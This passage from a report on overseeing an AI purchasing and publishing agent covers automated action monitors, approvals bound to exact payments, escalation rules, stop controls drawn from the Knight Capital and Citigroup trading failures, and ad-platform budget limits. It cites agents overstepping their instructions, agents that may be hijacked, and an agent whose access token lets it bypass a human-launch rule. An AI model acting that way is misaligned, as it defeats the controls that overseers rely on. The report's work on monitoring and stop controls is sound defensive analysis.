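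The retailer's best reason to plant errors is to measure *d*. If it plants three a day among its 15 or so requests, it has 60 results after 20 working days. If reviewers catch 36 of them, *d* is about 0.6, give or take 12 percentage points. With three reviewers, each has only 20 results, so the retailer can't say much about any one reviewer for several months. The estimate will be too high if the planted errors are easier to spot than real ones. The retailer also has to flag the fake requests in the payment system, so that it doesn't pay an invented supplier when a reviewer approves one.

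### A second, automated reviewer

Anthropic's automated check has two stages. The first is fast and errs on the side of blocking, and the second takes longer to review what the first flags. Anthropic reports that together they blocked 0.4 percent of 10,000 ordinary actions by its own employees' agents and missed 17 percent of 52 real actions in which an agent had overstepped its instructions. With only 52 cases, the true miss rate could be about 9 to 30 percent. If the 0.4 percent rate held for the retailer, the check would wrongly stop one or two of its 400 actions a day. But this check was built for programming, and one built for purchasing might not do as well.

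The check receives the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations, so those explanations can't affect whether it approves an action. The retailer's check could similarly compare an order with the standing rules, the stock level and the supplier's history, and exclude the agent's explanation of why the order is urgent.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the check correctly identified the action as dangerous but wrongly treated the user as having consented to it. At the retailer, the check might treat "get ready for the holidays" as permission to buy $900 of candles.

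The retailer then has to decide what happens to the actions the check flags. In Yan's experiment, a third group had an automated reviewer that referred all seven unwanted actions to the user, and users approved 46 percent of them. In a separate test without human reviewers, the monitoring system from *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* blocked what it flagged, and the share of attacks that did harm fell from 43.3 to 5.0 percent for one agent. So a check should block clear violations and pass only doubtful cases to a person. Anthropic says its check doesn't replace careful human review where the stakes are high.

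### Tying the approval to one action

Suppose that at 10:00 the finance manager approves a $1,200 payment to a photographer. At 10:05 the agent reads an email with "updated bank details" and changes the account number. If the system recorded only that she approved "the photographer's invoice", the money goes to the new account and the payment is still recorded as approved by her.

PYMNTS reports that finance chiefs are moving approval outside the agent and binding it to the exact amount, recipient and account. Blackburn, Hines and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Authority*, describe one way to do this, in a white paper for their company's own product:

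1. The system writes out the payment in a fixed format, including the payer, payee, account, amount and currency.
2. It computes a digest, a short code that changes if any of those details change.
3. The reviewer approves that digest, having seen the same details on her screen.
4. Just before paying, the system computes the digest again. If it differs from the approved one, the payment doesn't go out.
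5. The permission to pay works once and soon expires, so the agent can't reuse it for a second payment.

The photographer's new account number would produce a different digest, and the payment would fail. The same method works for pages. The product safety manager approves the exact text of a car seat page, so changing "18 kg" to "28 kg" cancels her approval.

Exact matching can be a nuisance when a supplier adds $4 for postage. The retailer could have the reviewer approve a maximum amount, while still fixing the payee and the account. The method ensures that the action matches what she approved, but it doesn't show whether she read the request.

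### The retailer's escalation rules

An escalation rule defines which events go to whom, how fast, and what happens if nobody replies. People tend to forget the last part, but an agent that works at night will often escalate when nobody is there to reply.

| Trigger | Who decides | Time allowed | If nobody answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order above $1,000 in total | Finance manager | 4 working hours | The order lapses |
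| New supplier | Buyer | 1 working day | The agent uses a listed supplier or goes without |
| Contract that renews | Buyer | 2 working days | The offer lapses |
| Health or safety claim | Product safety manager | 1 working day | The page stays unpublished |
| Price outside the band | Sales manager | 2 working hours | The old price stays |
| Product sold at a loss for a day | Marketing manager | 1 hour, from 9:00 | Advertising and reorders for that product pause |
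| Three blocked or refused actions in a row, or 20 in a day | Marketing manager | 30 minutes, day or night | The agent stops buying and publishing |
| More than 30 requests in a day | Finance director | Same day | The system accepts no more until the next day |

If the reviewer hasn't answered halfway through the time allowed, the system passes the request to a deputy. If the deputy doesn't answer either, the request lapses without approval. If silence counted as approval, an attacker could get an invoice paid by sending it on a Saturday night, when nobody is likely to check it. The retailer may lose a good advertising slot when a request lapses. If this happens often, it needs another reviewer or a higher threshold.

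The rule about repeated refusals comes from Anthropic's system, which stops and asks a person after three blocked actions in a row or 20 in a session. If no one is available, it ends the process. An agent that is repeatedly blocked may be confused or hijacked, and more attempts won't fix either problem. An approval system should also combine repeated alerts about the same fault into one, since people are unlikely to read a list as long as the 711 warnings that a Citigroup trader overrode in 2022.

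Each request should show:

- why it needs a person, for example "above $1,000"
- the rule or instruction that the agent is acting under, in its original words
- the exact payee, account and amount, or the exact text
- the combined effect, including earlier related actions
- whether the retailer can undo it, and until when
- links to the records behind these statements, with anything missing marked as missing

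For an order of 220 cushion covers at $5 each, the statement of the combined effect might read: "The warehouse holds 600 and sells 40 a week. This order would bring stock to about 20 weeks of sales." The purchasing system should generate this statement from the warehouse records. If the agent wrote it, the reviewer would be relying on the agent's own account to check its work.

These items largely match what people say they want. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), an interview and survey study of software practitioners, found that users cared whether an action matched what they wanted, whether they could undo it and whether they could work out later what had happened. How closely they watched the agent also depended on how tired they were and how much time they had.

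The reviewer needs enough time to read all this and the freedom to refuse, as a finance software executive argues in TechRadar's *Keeping control as AI agents gain autonomy*. Refusing shouldn't take more clicks than approving, or require a written explanation when approving doesn't. The marketing manager shouldn't assess the reviewer's performance, because the manager's results depend on the agent's purchases. If the reviewer refuses an order, the agent can resubmit it only if it has changed, and the new request has to show the change and the earlier refusal.

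## Stop controls and their failures in automated trading

A reviewer who refuses an order stops only that order. If a fault affects everything the agent does, somebody has to stop all of its work, including orders it has already begun. A stop control, called a kill switch in trading, is a means of immediately halting an agent's actions and cancelling those not yet completed. Brokers and banks have let software place orders for decades, and regulators have reconstructed some of the worst failures almost minute by minute.

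### Knight Capital, 1 August 2012

Knight Capital was a US broker involved in about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. One morning its software made billions of dollars of unintended share trades, and Knight lost more than $460 million on them. This account follows *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order against the firm by the SEC, the US securities regulator. Knight settled without admitting or denying the findings.

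The fault was in a program called SMARS, which split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. SMARS still contained an old feature, Power Peg, that Knight had stopped using in 2003. A counter added up the shares already traded and stopped Power Peg when the customer's order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the program, which left nothing to stop Power Peg. Knight did not require anyone to retest or remove unused code, and nobody noticed the problem.

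In late July 2012 Knight installed new code on its SMARS servers for a New York Stock Exchange programme that started on 1 August. The code was meant to replace an old feature called Power Peg, and it reused the "flag", a marker on an order, that had once switched Power Peg on. A technician missed one of the eight servers. Knight didn't require a second person to check the installation, and the SEC thought that a simple second check could have prevented what followed.

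From about 8:01 on 1 August, an internal system at Knight sent 97 emails to a group of employees, naming SMARS and the error "Power Peg disabled". Nobody had acted on the emails when the market opened at 9:30. Knight had not designed them as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them. Knight needed an alert that went to a particular person who had to respond.

When trading began, seven servers handled the new orders correctly. On the eighth, the flag switched on Power Peg, which sent orders without stopping. It turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades in 45 minutes. Another part of Knight's system had recorded that the customers' orders were complete but didn't send this information to SMARS. Knight checked orders entering SMARS but had no control that compared the orders leaving it with those that had entered.

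The unwanted shares collected in an account with a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected that limit to anything that could block an order. By the end, Knight had made net purchases of about $3.5 billion of shares in some companies and net sales of about $3.15 billion in others. If these positions grew at a steady pace, a working limit would have tripped within a second. Another trading group at Knight already had an automatic shutdown for some of its strategies.

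Senior employees watching a monitoring screen at the opening saw the positions building. The screen gave no alerts and didn't show the limits, so viewers had to remember what the limits were. It also lagged when trading was heavy. The account held positions from several sources, so staff couldn't quickly tell where these came from.

Knight had no procedure for such an incident and no guidance on when to disconnect a failing system. Its engineers looked for the cause while SMARS went on trading. In one attempted repair, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working. This must have seemed sensible, since the newest change is usually the first suspect, but those servers started running Power Peg as well. An instruction to disconnect first and investigate afterwards would have prevented this.

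Knight had a warning of sorts in October 2011, when one of its trading desks used test data by mistake and lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight fixed that system but didn't ask whether its other systems could send bad orders too.

### Citigroup, 2 May 2022

Citigroup's London brokerage had many of the controls that Knight lacked, and some of them worked. The UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) and Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) both investigated. Most of the timings and amounts below come from the FCA's *Final Notice* (2024), while the PRA's *Final Notice* (2024) has more on the firm's earlier problems.

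On a bank holiday morning, a trader wanted to sell $58 million of European shares to offset the risk of a client's trade, but typed 58 million into the quantity box instead of the dollar-value box. Each unit of the chosen index was worth more than $7,600, so the basket of orders came to $444 billion.

The trader checked the total in a field that multiplied the quantity by the index price. The price feed was down, so the system used −1 as the price and the field showed −58,000,000, which looked like the expected number. A safer system would have blocked the order until it could price it.

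At 8:56 a pop-up listed 711 warnings, of which 18 were visible without scrolling. Sixty-five were hard blocks. The other 646 were soft warnings, and one click on "Override soft warnings" dismissed them all. The last item on the list was the soft warning about the basket's total value: "Due to lack of market data, Wave notional cannot be found."

The hard blocks applied to single orders of more than $2 billion or 200 million shares and removed 58 of the 349 orders. A final box then displayed the correct remaining total, about $196 billion, and the trader clicked "OK". Citigroup had no hard limit on the total of a basket in London, though its New York desk had used one since 2013. Both regulators concluded that such a limit would have stopped the entire basket.

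| What happened to the basket | Orders | Value |
|---|---|---|
| The trader entered it | 349 | $444 billion |
| Hard blocks stopped part of it | 58 | $248 billion |
| The rest went to the trading system | 291 | $196 billion |
| The trading system rejected some orders, because data was missing or markets were closed | 7 | $7 billion |
| It accepted the others and began to sell | 284 | $189 billion |
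| Other controls suspended most of these during the selling | 242 | $163 billion |
| The remaining orders were still open when the trader cancelled | 42 | $24.6 billion |

As the table shows, published accounts differ on how much Citigroup blocked because they count different orders. The FCA's (2024) press release gives $255 billion, which includes $248 billion stopped by the hard blocks and $7 billion rejected by the trading system. Accounts that give $248 billion count only the hard blocks. Neither figure includes the $163 billion, because selling had already begun on those orders.

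Citigroup sold $1.4 billion of shares before the trader cancelled the rest, and it lost $48 million. The loss could have been far larger. The trader had picked a method that spreads sales over the day to get a good price, and this slow pace probably limited the damage at least as much as some of the controls did.

One Citigroup control suspended trading in a share if its price moved too far after the order arrived. Citigroup had raised the trigger from 5 to 15 percent in March 2020, when the pandemic made prices volatile, and did not review it for the next two years. At 15 percent, the control caught only 8 orders.

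The monitoring teams didn't stop the sale either. The team that normally monitored these orders was on leave and had handed over to another desk at 8:48, six minutes before the mistake. The covering desk didn't escalate any of the 284 alerts about large orders. It was busy with clients asking why the market had fallen and checked newswires for the cause. A separate risk team's system filtered out 226 of 234 suspension alerts. That team emailed the covering desk at 9:31, after the trader had cancelled the orders, and followed up four hours later when nobody replied.

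The trader who had placed the orders noticed something wrong at 9:07, while checking the desk's positions for another reason. Although the trader was at the keyboard, cancelling the orders took several attempts, and they stopped only at 9:10:30, more than three minutes later.

Within two weeks Citigroup had added a $4 billion hard limit on baskets, cut the limit on single orders to $250 million and returned the price trigger to 5 percent. The two fines totaled about £61.6 million. The PRA also found that Citigroup had tested its systems one at a time and never followed an order through all of them, a test that might have exposed the gaps. In another part of the business, traders had changed a control on maximum trade value 985 times in about a year without the required approval.

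### The rules for automated trading

The main US rule is Rule 15c3-5, often called the market access rule. It requires a broker to have controls that block certain orders before they reach the market. These are orders that would take a customer or the broker itself over a preset total, orders with an implausible price or size, and apparent duplicates. The broker must review the controls at least once a year, and its chief executive must certify each year that the controls comply with the rule.

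Knight broke this rule, which had applied to it for about a year. In March 2012, its chief executive had signed a certificate that, because of a drafting error, said only that Knight had "processes" to comply. He and the eight employees who had signed statements to him believed they were certifying that the controls themselves complied. The SEC found that, in its reviews, Knight had mainly listed its existing controls and confirmed that they worked as intended, without considering what would happen if SMARS went wrong. A retailer's finance director could sign a similar certificate in good faith every year.

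RTS 6, a set of EU technical standards for algorithmic trading, covers more of an algorithm's life, and the UK kept its own version after leaving the EU. Firms must test an algorithm before using it, watch its trading in real time and assess their own compliance every year. They must also have a kill function that can immediately cancel any or all of their unexecuted orders on any or all trading venues. To make it usable, a firm has to be able to tell which algorithm and which trader, desk or client is responsible for each order, information that would have helped Knight's staff.

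A kill function doesn't undo completed trades. If Knight had used one after ten minutes, it would have stopped buying but would still have owned everything it had already bought. The rules therefore also require limits that apply before an order is sent.

The FCA's *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* (2025) examined compliance at ten trading firms. All ten had adequate controls on orders before they reached the market, and many placed these controls at an internal gateway that blocked any order that broke a limit. Firms introduced algorithms slowly, starting with small pilot trades that staff examined closely. Many reviewed an established algorithm as strictly as a new one when they moved it to a new market. Many also kept a detailed inventory showing who owned each algorithm, who could operate it and where it traded.

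The gaps mostly involved people and documents. Some firms had not recorded who was responsible for their controls, or had policies that were out of date. Some compliance staff understood the algorithms too poorly to challenge them. Firms that used other companies' algorithms relied on the vendor's simulation tests, and some had little understanding of how the vendor had built the product. A retailer that rents its agent is in much the same position, and should at least test each new version of the vendor's model before the agent uses it to spend real money.

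The FCA's review is a useful list of good practices, but it can't show how much they reduce losses. The FCA worked from ten firms' self-assessments, supporting documents, data and meetings. It rarely gave numbers and reported nothing about how quickly a firm could stop an algorithm.

### The Bank of England on AI agents

Knight's and Citigroup's systems followed fixed instructions. In 2026 the Bank of England considered what would change if AI agents did the trading, but it had not introduced a market-wide stop for them.

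In February, outside experts in the Bank of England and FCA's Artificial Intelligence Consortium discussed whether agents might act too fast for existing kill switches and circuit breakers, which pause trading in a market when prices move sharply. Some members also worried that a kill switch could disrupt critical functions (*Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes*, Bank of England, 2026). In March, the Bank's Financial Policy Committee, which looks for risks to the whole financial system, asked the Bank and the FCA to do more work on agents in payments and markets (*Record of the Financial Policy Committee meeting on 27 March 2026*, Bank of England, 2026).

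One concern for the market as a whole is that many agents may respond to the same event in the same way. If they all sell when prices fall, prices fall further, even if each firm's agent stays within its own limits. Breeden (2026), in *Agents of change*, suggested that the Bank's research could explore market-wide guardrails, such as circuit breakers or kill switches, that would limit or stop trading if faulty AI models caused a meltdown. The Bank is running simulated markets with other central banking institutions to learn which features of an agent's design lead to herding.

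Andrew Bailey, governor of the Bank of England, wrote in September that understanding, testing and "credible points of intervention" must come before regulation (The Straits Times, *AI valuations could see 'sharper correction', Bank of England warns*). The trade publication Central Banking headlined its report *Bailey calls for AI kill switch ahead of regulation* (Popowicz, 2026), but a point of intervention could also be a spending limit or an approval. Bailey also wanted regulators to learn from incidents and near misses, and wanted models tested before and after deployment (The National, *Enhanced AI testing trumps regulation, says Bank of England governor*, 2026).

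By November the committee still thought that agents had limited use in the most important financial functions. It wanted safeguards to grow with the authority firms give their agents, according to Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026). In a survey the Bank and the FCA published in October, 46 percent of respondents had agents that could act within set restrictions, but only 2 percent had agents with broad autonomy.

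The retailer's vendor could cause herding if it finds a fault and switches off every customer's agent on the same afternoon. The retailer needs a plan for the orders its agent would leave unfinished.

### How well the lessons transfer

The retailer can't copy a trading firm's controls wholesale, because share trading has some advantages that purchasing and publishing lack.

A share order has a standard form, with a company, a number of shares and usually a price. Software can compare that price with trades made a moment earlier and reject anything far off. A buying guide has no price to check. A photo shoot does, but there may be no comparable price to check it against, and $80 and $400 could both be reasonable.

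All of Knight's faulty orders also left through SMARS, so disconnecting that one program would have stopped them. The retailer's agent, by contrast, might use a card, a bank account, two advertising platforms, an email account and the company website. If the retailer blocks only the card, the agent can still publish pages and make promises to suppliers. The retailer needs something like a trading firm's gateway, which it can build by routing payments through its purchasing system, pages through its publishing system and emails through one outgoing account.

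A trading firm can usually sell shares it bought by mistake, and it soon knows what the mistake cost, but the retailer can't return a photo shoot or find every parent who read the wrong weight limit.

The retailer has more time to stop a faulty system than Knight had. Knight's system made about 1,500 trades a second, whereas the agent makes about one payment every seven minutes. A faulty agent could make payments faster, but the hourly limit caps its spending at $2,000 in any 60 minutes, so an employee who is awake and watching can stop it before it has spent much. Publishing has no such limit yet. The retailer should add one, such as 50 pages in any hour, after which the publishing system accepts no more until somebody has checked.

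Several lessons from automated trading apply to the retailer with little change. The retailer can compare what the agent has done with what it was asked to do, which Knight did not do. If the marketing manager requested 40 photographs and the agent has ordered 60, the purchasing system should block further photography orders. The retailer can also set an end date for every temporary change to a limit. If the finance director doubles the daily budget for the holiday season, it should return to $10,000 in January unless she decides otherwise.

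The retailer could make almost the same mistake as Citigroup. If the buyer wants $900 of cushion covers at $5 each and the agent enters 900 as the quantity, the order comes to $4,500, and the $1,000 limit on the whole order holds it for approval. The system should also hold the order if it can't find the price, rather than assume one as Citigroup's did.

Both cases are disasters, and regulators wrote them up knowing how they ended. They are good evidence that a missing control can be very costly, but they provide much less information about how often a working stop control prevents a loss or halts a system that was working properly.

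### Stopping the agent without leaving work half done

A stop can cause losses if it interrupts a transaction partway through. The PRA describes how this happened at Citigroup in May 2018. A desk had to buy and sell the same 3.5 million shares at the closing price, so that the two orders would cancel out. The exchange rejected both because they were too large. Staff noticed the rejected purchase and resubmitted part of it, but didn't notice the rejected sale until the auction had closed. Citigroup bought 2 million shares without selling any, which pushed up the price, and lost $2.7 million when the price fell back the next morning.

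Suppose the retailer's agent is preparing a sale on kettles. It has changed the price on 60 of 100 pages, ordered 80 kettles and moved advertising money to the campaign. Then somebody in IT shuts the agent down. The advertisements keep running, the supplier ships the kettles, and customers see different prices depending on the page they open.

The retailer needs two kinds of stop. A pause prevents the agent from starting anything new but lets it finish what it has begun, which suits ordinary reasons for stopping, such as a budget cut. A full stop immediately removes all of the agent's access. It is the right choice if the agent might be faulty or hijacked, because nobody should then rely on it to finish its work. It is also the right choice when nobody is sure which kind of problem it is.

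After a full stop, people have to finish the work, so they need a list of what the agent has committed the retailer to. The purchasing and publishing systems should keep this list and add each item before the agent's action goes out. If they add it afterwards, a stop between the two steps could leave an order that nobody at the retailer knows about.

A full stop would then work like this:

1. One button tells the purchasing, publishing and email systems to refuse anything from the agent, and cancels its passwords and payment tokens.
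2. The same systems cancel payments they have not yet sent, scheduled pages and unsent emails.
3. The advertising platforms pause the campaigns that the agent controls.
4. Employees work through the list of open commitments, starting with the nearest deadline.
5. IT looks for the cause while the agent is disconnected, and keeps its records as they were.

Like a hard limit, the button must work from outside the agent.

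| Open commitment | If nobody deals with it | What the retailer does |
|---|---|---|
| Order placed but not paid | The supplier ships and sends an invoice | The buyer confirms it, or cancels while the contract still allows |
| Goods paid for but not delivered | They arrive and nobody expects them | The warehouse gets the order details |
| Advertising campaign | It goes on spending | The platform pauses it, and the marketing manager decides whether to resume |
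| Price changed on some pages | Customers see two prices | The publishing system restores the last complete set of prices |
| Offer sent to a supplier | The supplier may accept it | The buyer withdraws or honours it |

Sales already made at the lower price still stand, so the sales manager has to honour them or contact the customers.

Stopping the agent could disrupt critical functions here too. If only the agent can edit product pages, nobody could correct a wrong weight limit online after a stop. At least two employees should be able to take down a page, pay an urgent invoice and reorder packaging by hand, and should do each task occasionally so that they remember how.

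People hesitate to stop a system that may be working, so it helps to compare the costs beforehand. In an hour the agent makes about 8 payments. At the earlier estimate of $10 for each delay, a one-hour stop costs $80, and sorting out open commitments might bring it to $200. A fault could waste $2,000 in that hour. If *q* is the chance that the fault is real and would waste the full amount, stopping is worth it when

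*q* × $2,000 > $200, which means when *q* is above 10 percent.

An employee who sees only a 20 percent chance that something is wrong should therefore press the button, and the marketing manager should thank her even if it was a false alarm. This calculation leaves out harm from published pages, which would usually be a reason to stop sooner.

Restarting the agent should require two people, even though one person can stop it. IT explains what went wrong and what IT changed, and the finance director then decides whether the agent may spend again. She can let it spend $200 in the first hour, much as trading firms start with small pilot trades. Before the agent resumes spending, the purchasing system has to make sure it doesn't repeat work it had already done. If every order has its own number and the system refuses to pay for the same order number twice, a restarted agent can't pay for the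 80 kettles again.

The retailer should also practise stopping the agent every three months. On an ordinary working day, somebody presses the stop button and measures how long it takes until the agent is locked out of every account. IT then tries to place a small test order, publish a test page and send a test email from the agent's accounts, all of which should fail. At least one drill a year should take place while the usual people are on holiday, so that the retailer can find delays, such as a deputy spending half an hour looking for the advertising platform's password, while the agent is still working properly.

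## Goals and budgets handed to automated advertising platforms

Stopping the retailer's agent doesn't stop its advertisements, because software at Google and Meta places them. When the agent puts $4,000 into a campaign, this second automated system spends the money on thousands of small purchases that nobody at the retailer sees. Advertisers have delegated goals and budgets to such systems for years, and some of the results have been expensive.

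### What the advertiser sets and what the platform chooses

Google's most automated type of campaign is Performance Max. The advertiser supplies a goal, such as sales, along with a budget, images and a feed of product data. Google's software then decides where to advertise across Search, YouTube, Gmail, Maps and other Google channels, and how much to bid for each advertising slot. Google's *About Performance Max campaigns* also lists audiences, "creatives" (the advertisements themselves) and attribution among the tasks its AI handles. Attribution means deciding which advertisement gets credit for a sale, so Google's software also evaluates the results of its own decisions.

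Meta's equivalent is Advantage+. According to Meta's *Advantage+ Campaign Experience for Sales, App, and Leads*, a campaign counts as Advantage+ when Meta's software chooses the audience and placements and divides the budget. Advantage+ shopping campaigns used to be a separate product, which Meta (2025) scheduled to end in early 2026. After that, advertisers get the same automation through the settings of an ordinary campaign. The trade publication PPC Land reports that Advantage+ was bringing in more than $75 billion a year by the second quarter of 2026, up from roughly $20 billion at the end of 2024. This would be a little under a third of Meta's advertising revenue.

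An outside AI agent can manage campaigns through the interfaces that Meta provides for other software. Meta's *Ad Set Budget Sharing* (2025) includes a short request that creates a campaign, and a program needs only an access token to send it. Under the retailer's matrix, a person must launch every new campaign, but an agent whose token can create campaigns can bypass this rule. Google also has a tool in beta called Ask Advisor, which gives advertisers advice from the company that sells them the ads.

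### What a daily budget allows

On these platforms a daily budget is an average, and the platform may charge much more on a particular day. The table shows what each platform can charge on a daily budget of $100.

| Platform | Most in one day | Most over a longer period |
|---|---|---|
| Google, most campaigns | $200 | $3,040 a month |
| Google, paying only for conversions | No daily limit | $3,040 a month |
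| Meta | $175 | $700 a week |
| Meta, with budget sharing | $210 | $840 a week |
| ChatGPT Ads | $200 | $700 in seven days |

Google's *About spending limits* sets the monthly limit at 30.4 times the daily budget, because an average month has 30.4 days. If a campaign's costs exceed the daily or monthly limit, Google pays the difference. Jon Loomer Digital's *Increased Budget Flexibility* reported that Meta raised the amount it can spend above the daily budget from 25 percent to 75 percent. Budget sharing lets one ad set, a group of advertisements with its own budget, borrow up to 20 percent from others in the same campaign, which raises its limit without adding money to the campaign.

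Suppose the retailer's agent enters daily budgets of $4,000 at Google and $2,000 at Meta. On a busy day the two companies can charge $8,000 and $3,500, which together exceed the $10,000 the agent may spend on everything. Google could charge $8,000 a day for 15 days before its monthly limit stopped the campaign. The retailer's purchasing system won't prevent the overspending if it sees the charges only after the advertisements have run. A card that refuses the charges won't prevent it either, since the retailer would probably still owe the money.

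The retailer has to enter a daily budget of $2,000 to be sure of paying Google no more than $4,000 on any day. The monthly limit then falls to $60,800, so it can't spend $4,000 every day. The finance director has to choose between a firm daily ceiling and a higher average. She should set the ceiling by the worst day, because something is likely to have gone wrong that day.

A platform can also change how it spends a given budget. Before June 2026, if a campaign had a $100 daily budget and ran on 20 days of the month, Google aimed to spend $2,000. Since 1 June, it has aimed to spend $3,040 over the same 20 days. Google told advertisers to adjust their budgets if this affected their plans, but anyone who missed the notice could spend about 50% more without changing a setting.

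When an agent corrects a budget it set too high, the higher spending limit may still apply for the rest of the day. For ChatGPT Ads, OpenAI bases each day's maximum spend on the highest budget active at any point that day. If the agent enters $5,000 instead of $500 and fixes it a minute later, the campaign can still spend $10,000 that day, twice the mistaken budget.

### Meta's overspending in 2023 and 2024

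Early on Sunday 23 April 2023, a fault at Meta used up many advertisers' daily budgets within hours, at inflated prices and with few resulting sales. AdExchanger's *How Meta Has (Or Hasn’t) Responded To A Major Account Overspend Error* estimated the misspending at tens, perhaps hundreds, of millions of dollars.

Many advertisers had relied on cost caps, which limit what Meta may pay for a result such as a sale. They set their daily budgets far above what they expected to spend, so that strong morning sales wouldn't exhaust the budget by lunchtime. AdExchanger's *This Is What Caused Meta’s Overspending Glitch* traces the overspending partly to the failure of these cost caps and a tool for sending web visitors to apps. MediaPost's *Advertisers Advised To Pursue Meta For Refunds For Delivery, Overspend Glitch* describes a pacing fault that bunched a day's advertisements into the early hours.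 Both explanations could be correct.

A merchant who sold handmade clothes normally spent $50 to $150 on a Sunday, but her daily budget was $10,000 in case an influencer mentioned her shop. One Sunday, Meta spent $12,500, which was 25 percent over her budget and the most its rules then allowed. Meta maintained that accounts had stayed within those rules, but some other advertisers disputed this and reported spending well beyond their budgets, according to Social Media Today (2023).

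With a $500 budget, she could have lost at most $625, but she would also have limited her spending on the rare days when $5,000 of advertising paid off. Under the present 75 percent rule, she could lose up to $17,500 with her $10,000 budget.

Advertisers mostly noticed because of the prices. Some buyers saw the cost of a thousand views rise 200 to 500 percent from the day before. The price at least doubled for 36 percent of 3,000 advertisers, according to data from the analytics firm Varos reported by MediaPost. Others found out from Twitter. Meta updated a public status page and contacted some customers through its sales staff, but it put no alert in the affected accounts. AdExchanger wrote that thousands of businesses probably never learned they could ask for refunds.

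Meta began issuing refunds on 12 May, and Search Engine Land's *Meta starts refunding advertisers for overspending glitch* quotes Bloomberg's finding that the amounts were inconsistent. Six agency executives told AdExchanger that Meta's staff had led them to expect refunds of half to two thirds of the day's spending, probably as advertising credit. Advertisers had to document weeks of normal spending and returns to claim a refund. Meta rejected the clothes merchant's request within days, perhaps because she hadn't supplied all the documentation, and she used a line of credit to cover the shortfall.

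On Valentine's Day in 2024, the co-founder of a Philadelphia agency found that one of Meta's automated tools had spent about 75 percent of two clients' daily budgets within about two hours, according to The Verge's *Meta’s ‘set it and forget it’ AI ad tools are misfiring* (2024). A thousand views cost him about $250 that day, compared with less than $28 normally. Meta apologised after an outage that was probably the same incident, and advertisers faced a wait of four to eight weeks for refunds that were not guaranteed, as Search Engine Land's *Meta apologizes after ad error causes campaigns to overspend by ‘thousands’* reported.

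An alarm set at 100 percent of the budget would not have gone off that day, even though $1,000 of the clients' money bought about 4,000 views instead of about 36,000. The retailer therefore needs its own program to monitor the price, which could check every 15 minutes and pause the campaign if a thousand views cost more than twice the usual amount. The pause has to be automatic because the 2023 fault began while most advertisers were asleep. Prices also rise for good reasons before Christmas, so the marketing manager may need to raise that limit for a few weeks, with a set end date.

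### Why the goal matters more than the cap

When an automated advertising platform is working normally, the budget cap determines how much it spends, and the goal determines what it spends the money on. Suppose $10 of advertising will sell either a $100 lamp, on which the retailer makes $8 before advertising, or a $30 mug, on which it makes $15. If the retailer sets maximum revenue as the goal, the platform advertises lamps. With $4,000 a day it sells 400 of them, and the retailer loses $800. If the goal is maximum margin, the same $4,000 sells 400 mugs, and the retailer earns $2,000. A lower cap would reduce the loss on the lamps but wouldn't make them profitable.

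Google lets advertisers maximise either the number of conversions (purchases or other actions they want) or their total value. The second option helps a retailer only if the retailer reports its margin on each sale, minus returns, as the value. Otherwise the platform will maximise something other than what the retailer wants.

Margin is still an incomplete goal, because the platform can also meet it by advertising to people who were about to buy anyway. The campaign gets the credit when they click an ad and then buy. A system that is good at predicting who will buy may be especially good at finding these people.

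eBay tested how much this matters. Blake, Nosko and Tadelis (2015), in *Consumer Heterogeneity and Paid Search Effectiveness*, report large field experiments on the advertisements that eBay bought beside search results. In one, eBay stopped advertising on searches that included its own name at Yahoo and Microsoft, and continued at Google for comparison. Almost everybody who would have clicked the advertisement clicked eBay's free link instead, which replaced 99.5 percent of the lost clicks. eBay had been paying for visitors who already knew where they were going.

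People whose searches didn't mention eBay might have gone elsewhere if they hadn't seen an eBay advertisement. eBay switched off its advertisements for these searches on Google in about 30 percent of US regions, chosen at random, for 60 days. Sales there barely changed. The advertisements did persuade new and infrequent customers to buy, but most of the money went on frequent customers, who bought just as much without the advertisements. On average, eBay lost about 63 cents of every dollar it spent on them, with a wide margin of error. Estimates made without an experiment had shown far better returns, because people who click on an advertisement for a product often already want it.

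Advertising may still be worthwhile for a small retailer, because eBay's advertisements persuaded new customers, and far fewer people have heard of the small retailer than had heard of eBay. The experiments also measured short-term sales and predate Performance Max. They are a strong reason for another company to run its own test, but it can't use them to predict the result.

### Measuring the sales an advertisement causes

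Suppose the retailer spends $10,000 on a campaign, and the platform credits it with 400 sales at a margin of $40 each. The report shows $16,000 in margin, an apparent profit of $6,000.

Before the campaign, however, somebody had split 200,000 likely customers at random into two equal groups and shown the advertisements to only one. That group made the 400 purchases. The other group saw nothing and made 280. The advertisements therefore caused about 120 sales, or 30 percent of those credited to them:

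120 × $40 = $4,800, and $4,800 − $10,000 = −$5,200.

The campaign gained the retailer $4,800 and cost $10,000, so it lost $5,200. To break even, it needed to cause 250 of the 400 sales, or 62.5 percent.

Chance alone could make the two groups differ somewhat. With these numbers, the ads probably caused between about 70 and 170 sales, and even 170 would bring in only $6,800. In a test a tenth of the size, with 40 purchases against 28, the difference could easily be due to chance, so a small advertiser learns more from one long test than from short weekly ones.

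The marketing manager can fairly reply that some of the 120 customers will come back. If each sale the campaign caused eventually brings in more than $83 of margin, the campaign pays for itself. She should have to show this from the records of earlier customers, because without that evidence she could use the same argument to justify almost any amount of advertising.

The retailer's agent has no such doubts if it reads only the platform's report. Say it manages two campaigns:

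| Campaign | Reported margin per $1 spent | Share of sales caused | Actual margin per $1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $1.60 | 30% | $0.48 |
| B | $1.20 | 90% | $1.08 |

The agent will take money from B, which makes a small profit, and give it to A, which loses more than half of what it spends. The decision matrix lets the agent move money between campaigns on its own because a poor choice should show up in the next morning's sales figures, but when those figures are credited sales, a poor choice can look like an improvement. The retailer should multiply each platform's reported sales by the share its tests found, and give the agent only the corrected figures.

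### When the seller also measures

In Fama and Jensen's terms, a platform that places advertisements and then reports on their success handles both implementation and monitoring. It also earns more when the reported results lead the advertiser to spend more. This is a problem even when the reports are accurate. The 400 customers did see an advertisement and did buy, but the platform has little commercial reason to find out how many would have bought without it.

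The retailer can check part of this against its own orders. If Google claims 400 sales and Meta claims 300 in a week when the shop had 550 orders, both have claimed at least 150 of the same sales. The comparison can't show which platform, if either, caused those sales.

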